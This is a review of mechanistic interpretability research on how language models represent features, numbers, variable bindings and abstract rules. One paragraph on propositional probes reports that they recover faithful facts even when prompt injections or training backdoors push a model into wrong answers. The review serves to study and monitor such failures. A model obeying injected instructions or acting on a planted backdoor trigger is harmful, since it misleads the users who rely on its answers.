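Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing a batch of stable features damaged the reconstructed activations more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features responded more often to word fragments and punctuation, while stable ones more often tracked phrases and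 grammatical roles.

Although the unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Two people can describe the same flat sheet of paper with different pairs of axes. Similarly, each SAE may learn its own directions within a region that the model really uses, which would make the individual features partly a product of the method.

Stability also depends on the SAE's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a very small language model. Across three runs, 64% of features were stable when the SAE could use 64 at a time, but only 3% were when it could use 256, partly because most features were then almost never active. The stable features seem to be the same ones in each run, since matching features were active on the same tokens (median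 correlation 0.90). But the number of symbols in a language model can't depend on a setting in the researcher's tool, so a list of SAE features isn't yet an inventory of the model's symbols.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the true features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, in 100 dimensions. All four types of SAE they tested accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

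The researchers compared ordinary SAEs trained on real language models with SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted SAEs did almost as well on the usual tests. Descriptions of their features scored 0.88 at predicting when the features would be active, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The restricted SAEs also matched the ordinary ones when the researchers used features to edit facts, such as changing which country Paris is in without changing the language its people speak.

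A direction that stays close to its random starting value can still reflect learning. If its cosine with that value is 0.8, 36% of its squared length is in a new direction. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of the tests and don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

Stability across runs is a stricter test of a feature than a plausible description. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many features still received descriptions that scored well, but few were stable across runs. Even a stable feature may not be a separate unit, because a method that always cuts a continuous curve into the same pieces would also produce stable features.

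### Corners and circles

Some concepts seem to have separate, symbol-like codes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that Park and colleagues found that a contrast such as male and female corresponds to a direction, while a property without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, corresponds to a vector of a particular length. A category with several members forms a shape with one member at each corner, typically a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four). No corner lies between two others, so no member is a mixture of other members. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues also found that levels of a hierarchy lie at right angles. Moving from "animal" to "mammal" therefore needn't change how strongly the vector indicates an animal.

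This geometry is weaker evidence for discrete codes than it looks. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any small set of vectors forms a simplex. Random vectors in such a space are also nearly at right angles to each other. So the shapes count as evidence only if the vectors fit them better than vectors for randomly chosen words would.

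Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Bhalla and colleagues found the same circle in Llama 3.1-8B, as well as curved arrangements for colours, temperatures and ages. When they gradually moved activations from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so these arrangements affect the model's behaviour.

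Arranging the days of the week in a circle records which days are neighbours, which a set of separate symbols doesn't do. It also makes "two days after Friday" easy to compute, because adding two days is the same rotation whichever day you start from. But the circle itself doesn't prevent an activation from landing halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, which isn't a day.

Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs cover the weekday circle with several features, each of which responds mainly to one part of it. Someone reading the list of features would see several apparently separate day symbols and miss the circle that connects them. Short pieces can cover a circle in many ways, which also helps explain why features differ between runs.

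### Numbers as positions on several circles

Numbers are a good test case because people write them with explicit symbols. In Llama 3 8B, "347" is a single token, so the model's input doesn't show that it consists of a 3, a 4 and a 7. Levy and Geva nevertheless found in 2024 that language models represent each digit separately, as one of ten positions on its own circle. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read three-digit numbers as one token.

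Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a related but different code. They studied three mid-sized models and found that numbers lie on a generalised helix. An ordinary helix is like a spiral staircase, which goes round as it goes up. This one goes round several circles at different speeds. For a number a, the code consists of a itself together with

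cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A fixed matrix turns these nine numbers into a pattern in the activation. The period-10 circle completes a turn every ten numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 have the same position on it. The period-100 circle takes a hundred numbers to go round.

The two accounts match on the last digit but differ on the tens. In a digit-by-digit code, 27 and 29 have the same position on the tens circle, and going from 29 to 30 moves that position by 36 degrees. On the period-100 circle, every increase of 1 moves the position by 3.6 degrees, including the step from 29 to 30. The digit-by-digit code is more symbol-like, because the 2 in 27 and the 2 in 29 are the same filler in the same role.

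### An addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers with what they call the Clock algorithm. On each circle, the model turns the position of the first number by the angle of the second. For 27 + 35, the angles work out as follows:

| Period | Degrees per unit | Angle for 27 | Angle for 35 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 0 | The answer is even |
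| 5 | 72 | 144 | 0 | 144 | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 252 | 180 | 72 | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 97.2 | 126 | 223.2 | It ends in 62 |

The network doesn't store angles, only their cosines and sines. To add two angles α and β, it needs products of these:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the period-10 circle, 27 is (−0.31, −0.95) and 35 is (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.31, 0.95), the position of 2. Every term in the formulas multiplies a number from one code by a number from the other, so the result is a linear readout of the tensor product of the two codes. The model needs a non-linear step to compute such a product.

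The circles with shorter periods help separate nearby numbers such as 61 and 62, which are so close together on the period-100 circle that a little noise would confuse them. Suppose the model scores each possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between it and the computed position on each circle, then adding the four cosines. If the computed position is that of 62, then 62 scores 4, 61 about 1.1 and 72 about 3.8. The number 162 also scores 4, so the model needs the part of the code that increases steadily with the number to rule it out.

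In this simplified version, the most likely mistake is to be off by ten, and being off by one is much less likely. This fits Levy and Geva's observation that language models' numerical errors are often spread across the digits of the answer instead of clustering around the correct value.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their account with causal interventions and found strong evidence that models use the helix for addition and subtraction. They also found that it plays some part in multiplication, division and modular arithmetic.

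### One algorithm or many shortcuts?

Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They examined individual neurons and found that many implement simple rules of thumb. One neuron might respond when an answer falls in a certain range, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder when divided. Each neuron makes some answers more likely, and together they make the correct answer the most likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

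In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. *Close enough?* summarises a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that found a similar division of labour in smaller models. The feed-forward layers used slowly changing waves to approximate the answer's size, while the attention layers used quickly changing ones to compute remainders.

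These findings overlap. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is responding to the period-10 circle, and a neuron that responds to a range is responding to the parts of the code with longer periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used helices to model individual neurons' responses. The accounts still differ over whether one general procedure produces the answer. Tests with two-digit numbers can't easily settle that, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a large enough collection of shortcuts could cover them all. An experiment that edits the code for a number might settle it. If a researcher moved the code for 27 halfway towards 28, the answer's code would also move halfway in a model that used rotation, but it would jump in a model that used rules with sharp boundaries.

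Different networks may also add in different ways. Štefánik and colleagues found that pretrained language models from different families share these wave-like codes for numbers. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, the way the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether such codes appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the code the model learns depends on the training method.

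### When does a continuous code count as a symbol?

An ordinary computer also represents symbols with continuous quantities, since each 0 or 1 is a range of voltages. The symbols count as discrete because each circuit restores the voltage to a clean level before passing it on, so small errors don't build up. Plate's clean-up memory similarly corrects a noisy vector by replacing it with the most similar stored vector.

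A transformer has a step like this at its output, where the highest-scoring token is the same throughout a region of activation space. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) shows that these regions divide the space into one cell per token, with flat boundaries between cells. It proposes defining the concept "dog" as the cell for that token, and "pet" as several cells together. When the system adds the chosen token to the text, the model reads it back as an exact embedding, so any imprecision within the cell disappears. But this definition covers only what the model is about to write, and it gives "northeastern" no cell of its own.

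It is less clear whether anything similar happens between the layers. Word recovery is the best candidate, because different splits of a word, and sometimes misspellings, lead to nearly the same vector. Numbers look less promising. *Close enough?* reports that Štefánik and colleagues could predict a model's accuracy at arithmetic from how closely the answer's code matched ideal waves, which suggests that imprecision in the code often reaches the output uncorrected.

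Numbers on the helix also differ from symbols because their positions reflect their size and remainders, and addition by rotation works only because of that. The shape of the digit 7 has nothing to do with its size, so a calculator needs rules for what to do with it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* also describes the work of Hu and colleagues, who argue that concepts such as numbers consist of relations that stay stable across contexts. On that view, 27 can keep its identity even when its vector changes, as long as it stays in the same place relative to 26 and 37. This identity is stable, but it depends on the whole arrangement of numbers, so you couldn't give 27 an arbitrary new vector the way you could replace the digit 7 with any other mark.

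## How does a model track which value belongs to which name?

A model can learn what "green" and "square" mean during training, but it can learn that the square is green and the circle is blue only from the text it is given. It therefore has to record these pairings in its activations. Programs are a purer case of this problem, because only the assignment "a = 3" connects the letter a to the value 3.

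### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. For "a green square and a blue circle", the activations at the four words would be

green + t₁, square + s₁, blue + t₂, circle + s₂

The vectors t₁ and s₁ differ, but the model treats them as a match. If you ask for the square's colour, it retrieves the colour whose tag matches the tag on "square".

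Tags work here because each word keeps its own position, so t₁ stays with green. If you summed all four activations into one vector, you would lose the pairing, because (green + t₁) + (blue + t₂) equals (green + t₂) + (blue + t₁). Addition loses track of who chased whom in the same way.

Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their tests on LLaMA-30b, a 2023 model. They gave it short texts that might, for example, place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives. In the first test, they ran the model on a second text with other names and countries, and copied the activation of its first country over the activation of "France". If that country was Japan, the model still placed Bob in Bangkok but now placed Alice in Tokyo, even though the second text had paired Japan with someone else. So the activation seems to hold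 a country and a tag, but not the name of the person paired with that country.

The tag also isn't just the word's position. In these models, attention heads compute position again at every layer, so the researchers could change where an activation appeared to be without changing its contents. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names, or of the two countries, had little effect on the answers.

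The most direct test was to swap the tags themselves. The researchers averaged the difference between the second country's activation and the first's over 500 samples. Because the countries varied, their contributions roughly cancelled out, leaving t₂ − t₁. Adding this to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the original pairing.

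| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

A model choosing at random between the two cities would have scored about 50%, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. The last row shows that a second swap undoes the first. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

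### How general are the tags?

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and the edits worked better in larger models. The IDs also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, they replaced the original IDs with IDs estimated from other texts. IDs from sentences about people's favourite foods gave 80% accuracy and IDs from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for IDs from the same task. So a binding ID doesn't depend much on what it is attached to, as you would expect of a symbol.

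The model doesn't always use tags, however. In a multiple-choice task, a related model called Tulu-13b had to learn from the prompt which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Its activations at the end of the word "Negative" represented the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Copying the activations at "ative" and the following space from a prompt with the letters reversed was almost enough to reverse the model's answers.

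Tags are also less discrete than the variable names in a program. The researchers made new tags by mixing existing ones, and many of the mixtures worked. When two pairs had very similar tags, accuracy fell to about 50%, and it recovered as the tags became less similar. A computer, by contrast, distinguishes similar variable names, such as x1 and x2, as reliably as dissimilar ones.

### Reading whole facts out of a model

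If tags mark which items belong together, you should be able to read facts out of a model by finding the items and comparing their tags. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a tool that does this. Given the activations for "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the tool is meant to recover LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

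The tool has one ordinary probe each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe identifies which item of its kind, if any, a token represents. For every country, occupation or food, the tool then picks the name with the best-matching tag. Because the tool assembles facts from parts, its probes have to recognise far fewer items than there are possible facts. For example, fifty names and fifty countries make 2,500 possible pairs but only 100 items.

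To compare tags, the researchers first had to find the directions in which they lie. They took a text with two pairs and moved both pairs' tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess. Then they considered small changes, x to the name's activation and y to the country's, and asked which combinations would bring the right answer back. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is roughly

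F(x, y) = ½ + xᵀHy

The matrix H shows which directions at a name match which directions at a country. It is the second derivative of F, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y. The researchers kept only the few strongest directions in H and called them the binding subspace. They computed this subspace from texts about two people, but could also use it to exchange pairings in texts about three.

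The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the probes by the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both the extracted set and the true set, divided by the number in either. With six true facts, getting five right and adding one false one scores 5/7. On the stories and translations, the probes came within 10% of the score from prompting the model for the facts.

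The probes are most useful when the model's answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues tested them with prompt injections (misleading instructions placed in the text), backdoors (bad behaviour planted in training and set off by a trigger) and gender bias. In all three settings, the facts the probes extracted were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. This suggests that the model had often paired people with the right attributes and went wrong later, when it answered.

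The tool labels every name-country pair LivesIn because countries appear in these texts only as places where people live. It does not detect the relation itself, so it might well output LivesIn(Alice, Laos) for "Alice fled Laos". Tags mark two items as belonging together, but the model must represent their grammatical roles in some other way.

### Following a pointer

Matching tags don't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories about what characters believe. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

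A model can track which value belongs to which name through a mechanism called a lookback, which works much like a cloakroom ticket. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits next to the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place where the model will need the payload. An attention head computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. When the query and key match, the head copies the payload to the pointer's location.

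For the question about Carla and the cup, Prakash and colleagues' account has four steps:

1. In layers 20–34, each character and object carries an ordering ID that marks it as the first or second of its kind.
2. By layers 33–38, the activation at "coffee" holds copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup, along with an ID of its own. In effect, it records "second character, second object, second drink".
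3. The question brings "second character" and "second object" to the final token. They match the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink".
4. The final token carries "second drink" through layers 34–52. Between layers 52 and 56, another lookback exchanges it for the word "coffee".

The researchers tested the last step with a second story that reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks. The right answer to the same question was tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied the final token's activation from the run on this story into the run on the original. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, but when they copied it from layers 34–52, it answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer for both stories, but it is the first drink in the original. So the activation in those layers must have carried something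 like "first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

In another test, the researchers swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and objects. The address and the pointer are both copied from these IDs, so the swap changes both and should not change the answer, just as renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model answered with the other drink.

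If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model has to update Bob's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues found evidence that it does this with another lookback. They copied in activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla. This changed the answer when they replaced the activations at the sentence about seeing in layers 10–23, or at the question in layers after 31. In the layers between, they had to replace both, as expected if an address in one place has to match a pointer in the other. The payload seems to be Carla's ordering ID, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

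The experiments used only stories the model had answered correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds but provide little evidence about why it sometimes fails.

### Position, name or answer?

An ordering ID identifies an item by its place in a sequence, but a model could use other cues. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. Suppose the text is "The pie is in box A, the jam is in box Z and the tea is in box M", and the question is where the jam is.

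- A positional mechanism notes that jam is in the second group and returns the second group's box.
- A lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word "jam" and returns its box.
- A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer itself. An earlier step has already picked out Z, and the pointer then leads back to the Z in the text so that the model can output it.

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals all give Z, so you can't distinguish them with ordinary questions. You can distinguish them by copying the activation that carries the result into a run on "The jam is in box M, the pie is in box A and the tea is in box Z". A positional signal then leads to A, a lexical one to M and a reflexive one to Z. If the new text doesn't mention box Z, the reflexive signal fails because it has nothing to point to.

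Each cue has a weakness. Position should become less reliable in long lists if neighbouring groups have similar tags, since Feng and Steinhardt found that models confuse similar tags. The word "jam" stays as distinctive in a list of twenty items, but it can't distinguish between two boxes that both contain jam. A model that combines the cues should therefore cope with more kinds of text than one that relies on a single cue.

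A 2026 paper, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looks for two of these cues in the queries and keys of attention heads. To isolate the lexical cue, for instance, it compares prompts that differ only in the item in the question. It recovers one subspace for order and another for word identity. The second has more dimensions, which makes sense because a short list has only a few positions but could contain any of thousands of words. With separate subspaces, researchers can edit the order information in a key without changing the word information, or the reverse.

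### One program, step by step

Here is how lookbacks could run the program a = 3, b = a, c = 5, print b. By the time the model reaches the end, three tokens hold the information that it needs:

| Token | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in "a = 3" | First variable | 3 |
| a in "b = a" | Second variable | 3, copied from the first statement |
| 5 in "c = 5" | Third variable | 5 |

In the second statement, the word "a" matches the earlier "a", which carries the ID "first variable". This ID points to the address at the 3, and an attention head copies the 3 into the second statement. At "print b", the word "b" matches the earlier "b" and picks up the ID "second variable". That ID leads to the second row of the table, and the model outputs 3.

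The model could also store only the pointer "first variable" at the second statement, then use one more lookup after "print b" to get the 3. You could tell the two methods apart by changing the activation at the 3 in a late layer. The output would change if the second statement held only a pointer, but would still be 3 if it already had its own copy of the value.

With either method, the lookups have to happen in order, because a head can only copy what earlier layers have already put in place. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can follow only a limited number of links in a single pass. It can follow more links by writing down intermediate results, such as "b is 3", and reading them back.

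The statement c = 5 helps detect shortcuts, because a model that printed the most recent number would answer 5 instead of 3. But a model that always printed the first number would answer 3 correctly without tracking which value belongs to which name, so a good test needs many programs, with the correct number in different positions.

### How do models learn to do this?

Models seem to go through a stage of using shortcuts. In *How do transformers learn variable binding in symbolic programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on symbolic programs. According to Prakash and colleagues, binding emerged over three phases of training, progressing from shallow heuristics to a fully systematic method.

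Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for the delay. Punctuation and keywords are frequent and easy to predict, so they dominate early training, and the model learns to attend to them. Softmax makes this hard to undo, because the training signal for a token's match score is proportional to the attention the token already receives. If an equals sign scores 10 points higher than the token the model should attend to, that token gets a weight of about 0.00005, and training barely changes its score.

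This account was tested on a four-layer transformer that learned programs such as "LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1". The training signal for variable names stayed weak at first and then rose sharply. Blocking the signal for punctuation and keywords made the model learn to bind values to names sooner, while adding noise to the signal for variables made it learn later. This supports the account, but the reported results come from a single random seed, so chance could explain part of the difference in speed.

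The evidence from larger models is less clear-cut. Zhao and Du tracked attention in Pythia-1.4B on chains such as "a = 42; b = a; c = b" and on similar chains of English sentences. They predicted that the model would learn to point to the previous link before it learned to fetch the final value. In English, attention did follow the chain one link at a time, and attention to the start of the chain grew later. But the link-by-link pattern was already present at the earliest checkpoint they examined, so they couldn't observe when or how suddenly it appeared. In code, the pattern appeared later and was weaker.

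They also looked for attention heads that link each use of a variable to its definition. To test whether these binding heads matter, they hid variable names in real code and had models fill them in. On Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 89.0% right. Disabling the eight strongest binding heads reduced this to 85.3%, while disabling eight random heads reduced it to 88.2%. The binding heads evidently help, but the model still got most names right without these eight. Other heads may do the same job, or the model may often be able to infer the name from the surrounding code.

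### Is there a binding subspace for variables in code?

Zhao and Du also report a "binding subspace" for variables. They generated 1,000 random programs with the variables a to z and collected a Qwen2.5 model's activations wherever a program referred to a variable. They trained a probe to predict the variable's name and kept the 30 numbers in the activation that the probe relied on most. When they plotted the result in two dimensions, each letter formed its own cluster.

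This is much weaker evidence than the name suggests. The researchers selected those 30 numbers because they predict the letter, so clusters by letter are expected. The activations also come from the tokens that spell the letters, and a model almost has to represent the token it has just read. The plot does show stable identity, since a variable's name keeps a similar code in different programs. But binding concerns which value goes with the name, and nothing in the plot depends on the values. Feng and Steinhardt edited tags to see whether the model would then use a different value, but the researchers here did not try this with their subspace.

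Another of their findings raises a puzzle. In one binding head, the matrix that compares queries with keys was close to rank one, meaning that it nearly reduces to the product of two vectors, u and v. Its match score is then roughly

(u · current token) × (v · earlier token)

Zhao and Du interpret this as a precise pointer, but the first factor is the same for every earlier token, so the current token can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the head's ranking of earlier tokens. Such a head could find "a definition" but, without help from word position, it couldn't choose among the definitions of 26 variables. Matching each name to its own definition needs more dimensions, either in other heads or in the small part of the matrix that this approximation leaves out.

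### Variable or marker of order?

Like variables, the tags in these experiments attach to any content and carry over to new tasks, and a model can follow one to retrieve a value it hasn't yet looked up. But the evidence so far suggests that they mostly record order. The ordering IDs stand for "first" and "second" rather than "Bob" and "Carla", so reversing the sentences in a story changes which ID each character gets.

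That doesn't rule out variables. A compiled program usually doesn't use its variables' names when it runs either, because the compiler has replaced them with memory addresses, which it may well have assigned in order. The program still has variables because the computer keeps the connection between each name and its current value up to date. Texts that state each fact once and never change it can't be used to test whether a model does that too.

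A program that reassigns a name would be a better test. After `a = 3`, `b = a`, `a = 7`, a system with real variables has `a` equal to 7 and `b` equal to 3. A model that always returns the first value given to `a` would get `a` wrong. A model that stores only the name `a` for `b`, and looks it up at the end, would get `b` wrong. For now, "address" is a better word than "variable" for a model's tags. It would be reasonable to call them variables if the model got both values right in long programs with many such changes, and if editing one tag redirected one variable without disturbing the others.

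## Can a model apply a rule regardless of which symbols fill it?

Besides looking up the values of variables, programs apply rules that work whatever those values are. A simple test of whether a model can do this uses identity rules, which specify only which items in a sequence are the same. For example, "iac ilege iac" follows the rule ABA, and "iac ilege ilege" follows ABB. Marcus and colleagues used such rules in 1999 to look for symbol processing in seven-month-old infants. If the tokens are random, a language model can't succeed by remembering which ones usually occur together.

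Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts like this one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right continuation is "ks". Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

### One prompt, three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that three types of attention head solve the problem, one after another:

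1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", the query matches the key at the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. But the value that the head copies isn't "iac". It is the matched token's place in its example, "first item", which serves as the variable A. The second "ptest" gets the same variable. Under ABB, the match would be with the second item, which gives B.
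2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, predict the next variable. At the final caret, they attend to the third item of each finished example and copy its variable, A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They attend to the item in the unfinished example that goes with A, and copy "ks".

The last stage works only if something marks "ks" as the A of its example. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a mark to the token's activation, much like a binding ID.

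### Finding the heads

To find heads that carry variables, the researchers paired prompts that have the same answer under different rules:

| Finished examples | Unfinished example | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ABB | ks |

They then used causal mediation analysis, copying a head's output from the second prompt into the first. The third item of each example is the same token in both prompts, and the correct answer is also the same, so copying the output of a head that carries only those tokens should change nothing. If the head carries variables, copying its output should change A to B and make the model answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying outputs at the third items identifies symbol abstraction heads, and copying them at the final caret identifies symbolic induction heads.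 To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens.

They measured how far each edit raised the model's score for "ixe" relative to "ks". These scores are logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In Llama-3.1 70B, the largest single-head effects were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. Effects this small wouldn't reverse a confident answer, so each stage probably relies on several heads. Copying a whole layer's output had effects of up to about 1.5 for variables and 5 for tokens.

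In line with the proposal, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. The researchers also compared the heads' outputs across many prompts. Outputs that represent variables should be similar whenever the variable is the same, even if the tokens differ, while outputs that represent tokens should be similar whenever the token is the same. The table shows how strongly the similarities correlated with each pattern.

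| Type of head | Correlation with the variable pattern | Correlation with the token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Some of this agreement results from how the researchers selected the heads. They chose the first two types because their outputs affect the answer when the rule changes, so those outputs had to differ between ABA and ABB. The evidence for variables is that the outputs were also similar across prompts with no tokens in common, which the selection didn't guarantee.

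Finally, the researchers disabled the heads of each type, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect.

Yang and colleagues repeated the causal mediation analysis on 12 more models, for a total of 13 from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three types of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. They suggest that the mechanism may need a larger model or more training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 only on identity rules. These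 networks developed symbol abstraction heads, so small size alone can't be the obstacle.

### Ordinary induction heads

Olsson and colleagues described a simpler mechanism, the induction head, in 2022. If the current token appeared earlier, an induction head attends to the token that came after it and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. For example, if a text contains "Star Wars" and later "Star", the head makes "Wars" a more likely prediction. To find these heads, researchers give a model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it, and measure how much each head attends from a token in the copy to the one that followed its first occurrence. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13–15 heads that score above 0.3 on this measure in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters when the sequence has 128 tokens.

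Induction heads help models predict repeated sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling them reduced two small models' performance to chance on artificial token sequences, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm.

But an induction head that matches only the current token can't solve the running example. The current token is a caret, and the tokens that followed earlier carets ("ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe") don't include the correct answer, "ks". Symbolic induction heads instead use the current token's position within its example. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB, where the heads' queries and keys reflected an item's position more than the variable before it. Across all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, scores for ordinary and symbolic induction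 were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11).

### More examples strengthen the same heads

Llama-3.1 70B already does well with two examples, so studying it can't show how the mechanism behaves when a model still performs poorly. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) repeated the analysis on three smaller models, two from the original 13 and a new one, Qwen 3-4B.

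In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy rose from 17% with one example to 93% with four and 99% with ten. All three types of head were already detectable with one example. With more examples, mostly the same heads were responsible, but their effects became stronger. The leading symbolic induction head's effect rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports a similar result on different tasks. The relevant circuit became more important with more examples, and a model with 2 billion parameters had a weaker, noisier version of the circuit found in a 27-billion-parameter model.

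Wessel then copied the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one or none:

| Prompt that received the outputs | Rule | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | ABA | 17% | 88% |
| One example | ABB | 57% | 93% |
| No examples | ABA | 1% | 56% |
| No examples | ABB | 8% | 73% |

Without examples, "ks ^ ixe ^" has no right answer, so the 1% figure shows only that the model rarely answers "ks" by default. With the copied outputs, it followed ABA 56% of the time. Outputs from ABB prompts made it answer "ixe" to the same prompt. The symbolic induction heads must have contributed, because copying the retrieval heads' outputs alone gave only 18% on ABA. This comparison matters because the ten-example prompts ended with the same two tokens, so the retrieval heads' outputs could have already contained the answer.

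Wessel concludes that the circuit is present in the weights before the model receives any examples. In one sense this has to be true, because processing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The more informative finding is that the model keeps using the same heads as it gets more examples.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that some attention heads produce function vectors, which encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, if you average these heads' outputs over many prompts that demonstrate turning words into their opposites, then add the result to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model tends to give opposites. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* reports that a few sparse autoencoder features can approximate such vectors in Gemma 1 2B.

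Function vectors and symbolic induction seem to come from mostly the same heads. Yang and colleagues scored heads for both and found a correlation of 0.86. When they measured function vectors at the third item of each example instead, the function vector scores correlated with symbol abstraction (0.47) but hardly at all with symbolic induction (0.06). So the model may first work out the rule in each example and then combine the results. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a similar process in Gemma-2 2B.

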